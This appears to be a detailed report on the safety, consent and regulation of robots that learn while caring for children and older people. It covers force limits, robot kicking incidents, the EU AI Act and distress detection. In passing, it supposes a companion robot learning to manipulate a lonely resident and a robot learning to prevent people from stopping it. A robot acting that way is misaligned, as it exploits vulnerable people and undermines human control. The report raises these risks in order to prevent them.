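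*Dressing in Motion* (2026) reports a newer policy that also outperformed earlier methods in progress, tolerance of movement and comfort. It used separate policies for simulation and for the real robot, trained on separate data with nothing transferred between them, so its simulated results are not evidence that training in simulation makes a real robot safer. Neither project's results show what would happen with an 85-year-old care home resident who has a painful shoulder and cannot remember why a robot is dressing her.

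### Whose pain the limits reflect

Most designers take their contact limits from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for robots that share a workspace with people. According to Zanella and colleagues, the main measurements behind these limits came from 100 healthy adults at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed slowly on 29 parts of the body until the pressure began to hurt. For contact shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

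In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call most of these limits preliminary because they rest on unverified figures from the literature. They tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. One machine squeezed slowly while the person held a switch, and a pendulum struck a little faster each time until the person reported slight pain. Men and women had different thresholds in some places, so the researchers proposed a way to calculate limits for mixed groups of workers.

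Another experiment, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, found that pain began at forces below the limits in ISO/TS 15066, so some adults would feel pain from a robot that complies. But very few of the people who continued to the most pain they could bear had even a minor bruise. Healthy adults seem to have a margin between pain and injury. A frail person may have a smaller margin, since thin skin can tear and weak bones can break under loads that would not injure a young adult.

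The list of body parts is also poorly suited to care work. Behrens and colleagues tested the forehead, the temple and the chewing muscle, but not the lips, the teeth or the inside of the mouth. Their doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle as too dangerous. They note that the specification does not allow sharp shapes on a collaborative robot, and they class a contact area of half a square centimetre as sharp. The tip of a feeding robot's fork is much smaller than that. A designer who applies these limits to such a robot is using them for a tool and a part of the body that nobody measured.

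No comparable limits seem to exist for children or frail older people, and researchers would probably struggle to produce them the same way. The method requires participants who can tell discomfort from pain and stop the machine in time. An ethics committee is also unlikely to approve a study that hits a young child with increasing force until the child feels pain.

Crash-test dummies provide some evidence about children. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a service robot into a child dummy and an adult dummy at 3.1 metres per second, a slow running pace. They estimated the child's risk of serious injury at 14% for the head, 20% for the neck and 50% for the chest. The adult's main risk was a broken shin, at 33%. Either could also suffer a severe head injury from hitting the ground afterwards.

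One way to bring the risk of injury from the impact itself below 5% was to keep the speed under 1.5 metres per second. This is the relative speed of robot and child, so a robot rolling at 1 metre per second exceeds the limit if a child runs toward it at the same speed. A 5% chance of injury per collision is still very high for a robot that lives with a toddler. A home robot should move much more slowly than 1.5 metres per second whenever a child is nearby.

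### What the standards require

The main standard for robots that help people in daily life is ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), known as ISO 13482. It sets requirements for safe design, protective measures and instructions for use, in particular for mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist someone, and robots that carry people. In describing the standard, ISO (2014) warned that no complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts existed at the time. Manufacturers following the standard therefore had to deal with collisions without an agreed limit on how hard they could be.

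ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, will replace the current standard. It widens the scope to service robots in personal and commercial use, and its requirements take into account the conditions of physical contact. It does not cover medical uses, which could exclude a robot that a clinic uses for therapy. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), had no requirements for carrying people.

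The industrial standard does not fill these gaps. The force and pressure limits of ISO/TS 15066 now also appear, unchanged, in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which applies to factory robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the new edition excludes healthcare robots, service robots that deal with the public, consumer products for the home, and equipment for lifting people. A care robot that "meets the limits of ISO/TS 15066" therefore meets limits that were not written for the people it cares for. That is better than meeting none, but a reviewer shouldn't accept it as proof of safety.

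As Zanella and colleagues explain, the 2025 edition no longer treats a robot by itself as safe for collaboration; only a complete application can be described that way. This change is still worth adopting because the same arm may be acceptable with a soft sponge but not with a metal fork. A project should therefore have its own combination of robot, tool, task and person assessed.

Fixed limits also make it easier to assess a robot whose policy keeps changing, a problem that Eder and colleagues raised. Engineers can test the safety system with the worst movements they can devise, and they need to repeat the test only when the hardware, the tool or the safety software changes.

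### Learning robots in ordinary homes

Companies are now putting learning robots into homes without waiting for better limits. The Chinese company GigaAI unveiled a household humanoid called SeeLight S1 on 20 May 2026. Shen and Du (2026) report in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that the first 100 robots have entered household testing. In a model apartment in Wuhan, one S1 served breakfast in under eight minutes while another folded clothes. The robots learned these chores in less than a month of on-site training, and they are meant to keep learning as people use them.

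It is unclear how many of the 100 are in family homes. Zhu Zheng, who runs the SeeLight brand, told the reporters that trials to test and refine the robot would open to real households in the third quarter of 2026, "including homes with elderly residents, children and varying domestic needs". In the published interview, Zhu mentions children only as part of the variety that the robot needs to experience, and gives no speed limit, minimum age or rule about adult supervision.

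The S1's reported faults are mostly slowness. It could take more than five minutes to tidy four books and more than ten to fold one garment. A slow robot is less likely to hurt someone by hitting them. But the S1 sometimes spilled water when it reached for a mug, and spilling hot tea near a toddler on the floor would be a serious accident even if the robot moved slowly.

1X's *NEO* is a home humanoid that arrives with basic abilities. For a task it can't yet do, the owner can book a company employee to supervise it remotely while it learns. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* reports that the company planned to deliver the first robots to private customers in the United States by the end of 2026. The robot weighs about 30 kg and can reportedly lift 70 kg. A remote supervisor may prevent some early errors, but sees the room through the robot's cameras and isn't there to catch a child who falls.

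The Robot Report adds that owners can mark "no go" zones that NEO will never enter. These zones are fixed limits of the kind described above. A parent could use one to keep the robot out of a nursery, but it would not protect the child in rooms the robot can still enter, such as the kitchen.

Researchers who work with disabled people have been more careful about what a robot learns in a home setting. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, the robot brought objects to people with paralysis in a simulated kitchen, and the team chose to leave out feeding and complicated handovers. In the study planned by Moorman and colleagues, carers will teach their robot arms in a test home at a university. Both setups let researchers learn about messy home conditions before a vulnerable person has to live with the robot.

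### The humanoid that kicked a boy in June 2026

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a young boy in the abdomen during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, China. He doubled over in pain but had no serious injuries. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026) identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and reports that it was performing close to children without clear barriers. According to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026), the parents went to the police.

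Nothing published suggests that the robot was learning live when it kicked the boy, either by changing its policy in response to the crowd or by trying the kick to find out what would happen. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) describes such shows as displays of programmed moves, and reports that the boy had leaned in close while the robot was doing a spinning kick. The exact cause has not been established. The robot's makers may have used reinforcement learning in simulation to teach it to kick without falling over, which is a common method for such movements, but that learning would have been completed before the show.

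Press figures are too unreliable to establish how hard the robot's foot struck. Lim gives a force of about 100 newtons. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, quotes a joint torque of over 100 newton-metres and a weight of about 70 pounds (32 kg). Force and torque are different quantities, and one figure may have been mistaken for the other.

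Similar accidents had already happened. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, describes a five-year-old girl who lost four teeth when a Unitree robot kicked her in the face at a science museum in November 2025. In February 2026, a humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path in Chengdu and knocked over an older person. A month later, a dancing robot struck a child in the face and continued its routine, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026).

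After a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, the museum said that a human operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly, as 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) reports. The museum also said that the robot was in a "training and rehearsal" phase, which could easily be mistaken to mean that the robot was learning.

These cases therefore give fairly strong support for fixed limits, though they are weak evidence about learning robots. A barrier, or a rule that blocks large leg movements when anyone is within reach, would probably have prevented both kicks. An amusement-park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that their park bans large, fast movements while robots interact with children, and clears the crowd before any big move. The manager also said that the industry has no common standard and relies on each operator's self-discipline. A learning robot needs the same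 protections, with less room for error, because nobody can test in advance every movement it may make.

### Setting limits before a first meal

Suppose a care home wants a robot to feed a woman who cannot lift her arms but can speak and move her head. The home could let the robot learn how to pick up her food and which food she usually wants next. It should settle the rest before the first bite:

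- The spoon follows a fixed, slow path and stops a few centimetres from her lips, so that she leans forward to take the food.
- An occupational therapist presses the spoon gently against her lip with a force gauge, and she says when it becomes uncomfortable. Engineers set the robot's limit well below that.
- The robot uses a soft spoon and never a fork, and staff let hot food cool first.
- Each bite needs a signal from her, and silence means no.
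- She has a stop control that she can work with her head, and a carer trained to deal with choking sits within reach.

Measuring her own pain threshold partly makes up for the lack of limits for people like her, but it would not work for a resident with advanced dementia who cannot say when something hurts. If that resident also cannot lean toward the spoon or refuse it, a person should do the feeding.

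## Obtaining consent, ethical approval and legal permission

Some care home residents can decide for themselves whether a robot may feed them. Someone else has to decide for a young child or a person with advanced dementia. The project also needs an ethics committee's approval and must be legal. The committee has to approve the consent forms before the team invites anyone to take part, so the team should start by working out what people need to know before they decide.

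### Permission from a guardian or representative

A parent normally gives permission for a child. An adult with mild dementia can often still consent, because the ability to decide depends on the decision. Someone who can no longer manage money may still understand that a robot will give hints in a picture game. When an adult can't decide, the rules vary by country. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires researchers to consult someone who knows the adult, such as a daughter, about what the adult would want, but her advice doesn't count as consent.

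An ordinary consent form describes a treatment that stays the same. A learning robot will change after the person signs, and nobody can predict exactly how, but the form can state the limits of the change. For the day centre's memory coach, it might include the following:

| What the form must cover | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| The robot's behaviour will change | The robot will learn which hint to give you first and how long to wait. It will not learn anything else. |
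| Errors are likelier early on | Expect more mistakes in the first few sessions, such as a hint you don't need. You would be the third person to use this robot. |
| Who can stop it | You can stop at any time, and so can the therapist. The robot will never ask you to carry on. |
| What it records | We record your moves, your response times and the robot's hints. Slower responses could be a sign of illness. Would you want us to tell you? |
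| What happens if you leave | We will delete your records and everything the robot learned from you. |

The centre can make the last promise only if it has built the robot to allow this. It should also ask for consent again before the robot gains a new kind of action, before the therapist stops approving the robot's hints, and before anyone uses the data for another purpose.

Some parents will want more control than signing a consent form gives them. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, interviewed 19 US adults about social robots for the home. For a child's robot, participants wanted complete control over the data and preferred the robot to ask permission each time it used any. A robot that learns live may use data twice a second, which is too often to ask each time. After each session, a short list of what the robot recorded and changed, with a delete button,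 would give parents much of the same control.

About half of the participants did not know the term "social robot", so a demonstration may help parents more than a longer form. Participants also expected the US health-privacy law, HIPAA, to cover a home robot used for medical purposes, but Bell and colleagues report that it currently does not. A US family should therefore find out what the company promises to do with the recordings.

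Using a hidden operator is also a problem because it deceives the child. Bell and colleagues misled their participants by saying that they were helping a robot company. Their ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers later explained it to participants and offered to remove their data. A robot project can tell parents about the operator beforehand and explain it to the child after the last session.

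### Removing what the robot learned from someone who leaves

Deleting a recording is easy, but removing its influence on the robot's control policy can be difficult or impossible, depending on how the robot stores what it has learned.

If each person has a separate policy, the team can delete that person's policy. SPARC, the method in which an adult vets the robot's suggestions, stores each example separately, so an engineer can delete one child's examples if they are labelled by child.

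A shared table of scores is harder to correct because each update blends new experience into the old score. With a learning rate of 0.1, an old score still has a weight of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, after 20 further updates. The team cannot work out one person's share from the final table alone. It can recalculate the table without that person's data only if it has kept everyone else's records, which creates a privacy risk. The same is true of a neural network, where recalculating usually takes much more computation.

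If a participant withdraws, deleting their data and fully recalculating what the robot learned does not remove all of their influence. Their interactions partly shaped how the robot behaved towards later participants, whose reactions remain in the records.

The memory coach should therefore keep a separate policy for each person. If the centre wants later participants to benefit, it can ask each person at the end of the ten weeks whether it may add their data to a shared starting policy. The consent form should give the date after which the centre can no longer remove that data.

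### The person's own assent

A guardian's permission is not enough when the person can express a view. The main US rules on research with children, Subpart D of the Department of Health and Human Services' regulations, define assent as a child's active agreement, so failing to object does not count. A committee can waive assent for children who are too young or too ill to give it, or when the research offers an important health benefit unavailable elsewhere.

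In England and Wales, researchers must also respect an apparent objection from an adult who can't consent, unless what they are doing protects that adult from harm or discomfort.

Because the robot will behave differently after a month of learning, an adult should ask for the child's agreement at the start of every session, not only the first. The robot should preferably be switched off when the adult asks, because a child may find it hard to refuse a robot that is looking at them. Showing the child that the robot makes mistakes is better than explaining it. For example, the therapist can have the robot give one useful hint and one silly one, then say, "It sometimes gets things wrong because it's still learning. Do you want to play with it today?"

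### The argument that informed consent is not enough

In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that people may be unable to give informed consent to a social robot, however much they are told. Consent requires a person to understand what they are agreeing to and to choose freely, and a social robot can interfere with both.

A robot's lifelike features interfere with people's understanding of what they are consenting to, because people respond to a face, a voice and movement as if the robot were alive, even when they know it is a machine. Its appearance can also hide what it does. For example, a robot may close its eyes while a camera elsewhere stays on.

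A robot can interfere with free choice through social pressure. Berzuk and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot urged people to continue a dull task. The participants knew they could stop at any time, but almost half obeyed the robot. Some obeyed because they thought the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected.

Their main example is a published case of an autistic child who spent about 15 minutes with a NAO robot. An explanation may help the parents, but they may have to accept the company's terms unchanged or go without the robot. The child is much less likely to understand the robot's hidden abilities, and the robot is there to change his behaviour. They suggest that informed consent in such a case may be "merely a convenient legal fiction".

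Live learning strengthens their argument. A robot rewarded for a child's attention could learn which sounds and gestures stop that child from leaving, even if nobody designed it to.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but research ethics provides a good one. The committee must reject a dangerous study before any parent sees the consent form, so consent only has to establish whether this person wants to take part in something already reasonably safe. People can make that decision at home, with a human to answer their questions and no robot in the room.

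The reply works better for decisions to join than for decisions to leave, because people usually decide to leave while the robot is in front of them. A project can address this by making staff responsible for stopping the interaction and by preventing the robot from encouraging people to continue after they refuse. The reply also fails when a family buys a robot, because no committee will have checked the robot.

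Berzuk and colleagues recommend that designers be as open as possible about a robot's pretence and avoid anything that compromises a person's decision about whether to interact with it. They also compare robot companies to bars, which have a legal duty to protect their customers because they profit from selling them alcohol. Their paper is theoretical and based mainly on Canadian law, and the obedience experiment was artificial, but they still give a good reason not to accept a signed form as proof that a robot is safe.

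### What US committees mean by "minimal risk"

The US regulations call a risk *minimal* if the likelihood and size of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. For research with children, the level of risk determines what a committee can approve:

| Risk to the child | Main conditions | Parents' permission |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The team seeks assent and permission | One parent can be enough |
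| More than minimal, with a likely benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk and the balance is at least as good as with the alternatives | One parent can be enough |
| Slightly more than minimal, with no direct benefit | The experience resembles what the child already meets, and the study should yield vital knowledge about the child's condition | Normally both |
| Anything else | The federal department must approve the study after consulting experts | Normally both |

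Comparing a study's risks with those of "daily life" is ambiguous, because some children have much harder lives than others. If the risks were compared with each child's own life, researchers could expose an often-distressed child to more distress than a happy one. US advisory bodies have preferred to use the daily life of healthy children in safe surroundings. The ethics committee still has to judge how the particular child would experience the harm, since a loud cheer that most children enjoy could terrify an autistic child.

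These rules apply to research that the department funds or conducts, although many universities use them more widely. A company that improves its product by letting it learn in customers' homes may not legally be doing research, so its robot could face less scrutiny than one in a university study, even if it learns in a thousand homes.

### How the Declaration of Helsinki treats vulnerability

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki is the best-known international statement of ethics for medical research. Ethics committees often use it as a guide, although it isn't a law and may not cover a school tutoring project.

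The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki recognises that vulnerability can depend on circumstances and change over time. This is close to Florencia Luna's idea of layers of vulnerability, and it suits projects where both the person and the robot will change. Under the revision, researchers should also weigh the harm of excluding people against the harm of including them. Robots that learn only from healthy adults, for example, may work badly for people with dementia.

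Research that includes vulnerable people must respond to their health needs, and they must stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should include particularly vulnerable people only if the study can't be done with a less vulnerable group, or if excluding the more vulnerable people would worsen their disadvantages. Someone who can't consent may take part only if the study is likely to benefit them personally or carries minimal risk and burden. Researchers must seek assent from anyone able to give it, and should respect a refusal.

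For a learning robot, the condition about less vulnerable people requires the team to show what it has already taught the robot in simulation or with healthy adults. For each thing the robot has yet to learn, a committee can reasonably ask why it needs to learn it from a patient.

### Two versions of the same reading robot

In the supervised version of the hypothetical robot that helps an autistic child practise reading, a therapist sits with the child and approves each prompt from a list of 11 mild ones. In the free version, the robot is at the child's home and picks 20% of its prompts at random from the original 12, and nobody checks them.

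Exploration in the free version causes about 1.3 upsets a session. In the supervised version, if one of the 11 prompts is bad and the therapist misses it one time in 20, eight exploratory prompts cause 8 × 1/11 × 1/20, or about 0.04 upsets a session, which is one in roughly 27 sessions. The therapist is also there to comfort the child.

A US committee could reasonably call the supervised version minimal risk, since occasional unwelcome remarks are a normal part of a child's school day. The free version is hard to place in that category, because most healthy children don't get upset in three out of four reading sessions. The team could argue that the robot benefits the child, but the supervised version offers much the same benefit with less risk, so the free version fails the comparison with alternatives. The free version is also hard to place in the third category, because studying how a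 robot learns is unlikely to produce vital knowledge about autism.

The Declaration of Helsinki leads to a similar result. The supervised version could meet its requirements if the team has already tested the prompts with other people and the results would help autistic children. The free version exposes a child to avoidable distress, and parental consent does not make that acceptable.

This does not rule out all exploration without a supervisor. With the reviewed list, gentle prompts after mistakes and a cap of two random prompts a session, exploration causes about 0.09 upsets a session. A committee might accept that rate in a child's home, particularly if a parent is nearby and the robot has already been through a supervised stage.

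### Early participants bear more of the errors

When one policy serves everybody, the first participants use the robot before it has learned much, and later ones benefit from what it learned with them. Suppose the first person suffers eight upsets over the course, and each later person suffers 20% fewer than the one before. Twenty people suffer about 40 upsets in total, an average of two each, but the first five suffer about 27 of them and the last five about one in total. A consent form that gave the average would badly mislead the first person, so the memory coach's form should state the person's place in the order.

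The team could make the burden equal by erasing the robot's memory before each new person. Each person would then be upset eight times, for a total of 160 upsets, which is fairer in one sense but worse for nearly everybody. A better solution is to let the robot keep what it has learned and to protect the first people with the strictest limits and the closest supervision. The project should also offer them the improved robot afterwards if they want it.

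It also helps to start with the people who can most easily object, though the robot's learned policy may then fit them better than it fits later participants. The team should give the first person from a more vulnerable group the same extra protection as the very first participant.

Supervision affects who is most exposed to a robot's errors. In the school study, the earliest children were fairly safe because the teacher chose nearly all of the robot's actions. If a teacher hands control to the robot gradually, the people taking part when she stops checking its actions could face the most errors, even if they joined last.

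A separate policy for each person avoids some of this unfairness, because the person who suffers the errors also benefits from the improvement. Someone who leaves early may not see that benefit. Kiwi, the maths robot, needed about ten sessions to start settling on a difficulty, so a child who stopped after five would have helped to train a robot that never suited them. People whose illness may progress quickly, or who can take part only briefly, should have a robot that works acceptably from the first day.

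The Declaration of Helsinki does not allow the value of new knowledge to override the rights and interests of each participant. A committee should therefore judge the risk to the first participant separately, without averaging it over everyone who might benefit.

### What the EU AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* postponed several of these dates in July 2026 but left in place the ban on exploiting vulnerability, which has applied since 2 February 2025.

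Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers a system's effect as well as its objective, so it could apply to behaviour a robot learned by itself. Suppose a companion robot learns to act sad because a lonely resident then stays longer, and she starts missing meals to comfort it. Its maker could not escape the ban just by showing that nobody intended this. The ban would not apply to a robot that only gave an unwelcome hint, because that falls far short of significant harm.

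Article 5 also bans systems that infer people's emotions from their faces or other biometric data in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Selling a school robot that is rewarded when children smile would probably break this rule. A robot used for therapy in a clinic might fall under the medical exception.

The Act does not apply to systems that exist solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, this second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act may therefore not apply to a purely academic study in a school, but it does apply to a company testing a future product in the same classroom.

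### Testing with vulnerable people under the AI Act

The Act has special rules for testing *high-risk* systems in real-world conditions. These systems include some AI used in education, such as systems that assess what pupils have learned and use the results to steer their lessons. A tutoring robot could easily qualify as high-risk. The memory coach might not, unless its maker sells it as a medical device or it tries to read people's emotions.

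*Article 60* limits a test to six months, with one possible extension of six more, and requires appropriate protection for participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Because it does not define "appropriate", a testing plan should specify the protection, for example by listing the permitted actions and naming the adult who can stop the robot.

*Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024) requires freely given consent before the test begins. Participants must first receive clear information about its aims, conditions, expected duration and possible inconvenience. The Act appears to leave the rules for consent by a parent or representative to national law.

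Participants can leave at any time and ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. Leaving does not affect what the testers have already done, and the Act has no explicit rule about removing a person's influence from a learned policy. A project that promises to remove that influence therefore probably goes further than the Act requires.

The Act also requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This makes sense for software that recommends a school place, but nobody can reverse a robot's push or unkind remark, so the adult has to be able to stop the robot before it acts.

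These testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026 because the 2026 postponement did not cover them. It did delay the wider requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight. The National Law Review reports that the new date for uses including education is 2 December 2027. For now, a company may have to meet more detailed rules to test a tutoring robot than to sell one.

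### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a robot that changes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers many machines with powered moving parts. It has several requirements for what it calls "self-evolving behaviour", and applies from 20 January 2027:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way the manufacturer intended.
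- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this includes changes during a learning phase.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.

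The third requirement supports separating the learned policy from fixed limits. A feeding robot may learn which food a person wants next, but it can't change its speed limit. If machine learning performs the safety function and its behaviour can evolve, an outside body must assess that part before sale. A manufacturer can avoid this extra assessment by keeping the safety system fixed.

The Regulation also requires manufacturers to minimise stress on the person supervising the robot, taking into account the need to avoid a work rate set by the machine and monitoring that requires long concentration. The teacher in the school study had to answer a stream of suggestions while watching a child, so a commercial version of that robot might need a different design.

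The child or patient has less protection. The duty to reduce psychological stress refers to the operator, whom the Regulation defines as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A resident whom the robot feeds may not fit that definition. The Regulation also mainly covers injury and damage to health, so a robot could comply with it and still teach a child something false.

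A university or other organisation that builds a robot and puts it into service for its own use counts as the manufacturer under the Regulation. It cannot assume that the research exemption applies, because that exemption covers machinery specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories, and a classroom or care home is not a laboratory.

Under the 2026 amendment, most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery, and the European Commission must write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will have little technical guidance when the Regulation starts to apply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonised standards for AI are not yet available under the Regulation, though the safety requirements still apply in full.

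The amendment also lets each member state allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery, under a national framework that protects vulnerable participants. A company planning such a test should first check whether its country has adopted a framework.

### Which EU rules apply in December 2026

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerability | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
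| Ban on inferring emotions in schools and workplaces | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| Consent and protection in real-world tests of high-risk AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| National frameworks for testing high-risk AI in machinery | Optional for each member state since 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses, including some in education | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
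| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Equivalent AI requirements for machinery | Due by 2 August 2028 |

If the day centre buys a memory coach in December 2026, the seller can rely on the 2006 Machinery Directive, which covers robots placed on the market before 20 January 2027. But the coach would still be learning in February, after the new Machinery Regulation has replaced the Directive. The centre should therefore ask the manufacturer for the risk assessment that the Regulation requires, including how the robot's behaviour could change over the ten weeks, and attach it to the ethics committee application.

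## Watching for distress, stopping, and ending supervision

Once the day centre has its approvals, the safety of the people using the memory coach depends largely on someone noticing distress early and being free to end the session.

### How a session should run

Before the person arrives, the therapist tests the stop button and checks which version of the policy the robot is running. She also asks a relative or care worker how the person has been since the last session. Mornings are usually better for people with dementia. Largent, Morain and Karlawish (*Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, 2026) suggest avoiding late afternoons and evenings when assessing whether someone can consent, because symptoms can worsen then. People probably also find it harder to cope with a robot at those times.

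Someone who knows the person well, such as a daughter or regular carer, should sit in with the therapist for the first few sessions, because a familiar person can better tell an ordinary bad mood from a reaction to the robot. An engineer can monitor the software from the next room, so the person has one less stranger to deal with.

Anyone in the room, including the person the robot is learning from, may stop the session without giving a reason. Only the therapist may restart it, and nobody who wants the data should be able to overrule a stop.

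When someone presses the button, the coach stops talking, lowers its arms slowly and keeps a mild, friendly expression. In *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026), parents of children with developmental language disorder warned that a child may misread a robot's flat or unintended expression. A robot that freezes mid-gesture with a blank face could make a frightened child more afraid.

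The button must also stop the learning. The action filter still retires the last hint, but the policy should not change. If the software scored every stop as a failure, the coach could learn to prevent stops, for example by distracting a person who was about to leave.

Afterwards, the therapist stays with the person, says that the robot made a mistake and offers something familiar to do. She doesn't suggest another try that day. Someone phones the family the next day to ask about sleep and behaviour at home.

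### How people refuse without saying so

People with advanced dementia often refuse with their bodies. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* lists stiffening, gripping onto things, and verbal or physical aggression. It adds that the person may experience what professionals call agitation as anger or frustration. Staff who call it agitation may treat it as a symptom to manage when the person has a good reason to be angry with the robot.

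A refusal can build gradually. *Nurturing Attentiveness*, an observation study of personal care, describes a caregiver trying to clean the teeth of a person with advanced dementia. The person let go of the toothbrush twice and said "I don't want to" twice, but also said "be quickly then", which could pass for agreement. The person later shouted and, after about two minutes of unease, walked out. In such situations, caregivers sometimes pressed on without a clear signal to continue. A therapist watching the memory coach should therefore respond when someone first pushes the tablet away, rather than wait for a shout.

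Signs of distress can also be quiet. In *Effects of the Tovertafel® on apathy, social interaction and social activity*, a study of a game projector for people with dementia, observers recorded avoidance and withdrawal as well as pushing and hitting. In a study by Parreira and colleagues, when a robot repeatedly failed to understand children, their most frequent signs of disengagement were saying nothing and looking for the researcher.

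Largent and colleagues say that people can generally object without giving a reason or proving that they understand the study. They acknowledge that someone who walks out of a room may be refusing to take part or showing a symptom of their condition. Researchers can try to ease the person's distress, without cajoling, but should normally respect an objection that persists, even if a relative has consented. They should also normally exclude anyone whose response remains ambiguous. Largent and colleagues allow narrow exceptions, such as when the research offers a benefit that the person can't get elsewhere. The memory coach would not qualify, because a therapist can lead the same exercises.

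When signs of distress are unclear, it helps to know how the person usually reacts to change. The protocol for a trial of sound therapy through a mattress, *Effectiveness of Physio Acoustic Sound (PAS) therapy in demented nursing home residents*, required staff to stop if a resident resisted more than they usually did when their routine changed. The resident's representative and the care staff judged this together. Under this rule, though, someone who resists most new things would have to object more strongly than others before staff stopped. A clear refusal should always end the session, however often the person refuses other things.

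Nobody seems to have published a similar guide to how autistic children who speak little refuse a robot. The signs vary widely, and hand-flapping may mean delight in one child and distress in another, so before the first session parents and a teacher should write a one-page description of how the child shows enjoyment, unease and a wish to stop. An invented example is: "He hums when he is happy. If he goes still and covers one ear, he has had enough." Staff should not take stillness as agreement. The child can also practise handing over a red card that always ends the activity.

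### What automatic detectors catch and miss

Software could monitor the person as well. The best-known test of this idea, *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions* (Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2020), used about 21 hours of recordings of seven autistic children who had Kiwi, the maths robot, at home for about a month. People labelled whether the child was engaged in each video frame, and the researchers tested whether software could reproduce those labels from the child's face, gaze, voice and game results.

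The software scored about 90% on a measure called AUROC, which is easy to misread. It is the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen engaged moment above a randomly chosen disengaged one. The share of disengaged moments that it caught was much lower:

| Data used to train the software | Disengaged moments caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Other children | 61% | 39% |
| The same child's earlier sessions | 45% | 55% |
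| Random samples from all children and sessions | 82% | 18% |

A live robot cannot use random samples from all sessions, because some of those sessions have not happened yet.

The results were better for long disengaged spells. Jain and colleagues calculated that an alarm set to go off whenever the estimated probability of engagement averaged below 0.35 for three seconds would have caught 73% of disengaged spells longer than 9.5 seconds. It would also have gone off during 15% of engaged spells. In a session with eight long disengaged spells and 40 engaged ones, that means about two missed spells and six false alarms. These figures come from recordings, and the team never ran the detector during a live session.

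Disengagement is also different from distress. Children were labeled as engaged when they sought guidance from others in the room, so a child who turned to a parent because the robot was upsetting could be labeled as engaged. A child happily playing with other toys was labeled as disengaged.

Jain and colleagues wanted the alarm to trigger gestures or phrases that would win back the child's attention. But if the child is trying to stop, the robot would be coaxing them to continue. With vulnerable people, the alarm should alert an adult instead.

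The software had difficulty monitoring children at home. Its confidence that it had found the child's face was low in 38% of frames, and some caregivers turned the camera toward the floor during breaks. Kiwi ran without an operator but still relied on a nearby adult, because caregivers had to step in to end most of the long disengaged spells.

Even researchers with full recordings can disagree about whether children stayed engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues reported no decline in engagement over the month, but Jain and colleagues found a decline in all seven children they studied, apparently the same seven as in the Clabaugh study. One child's engagement fell from 82% of the time to 19%.

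Hong, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic Markers of Engagement in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, reanalysed these recordings and found that children's voices were smoother and less tense when they were engaged. The differences were small, with the largest about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the measurements follow a bell curve, that feature alone would pick out the engaged clip from a pair about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not build a detector. Software that relies on voice also has nothing to analyse when a child goes quiet.

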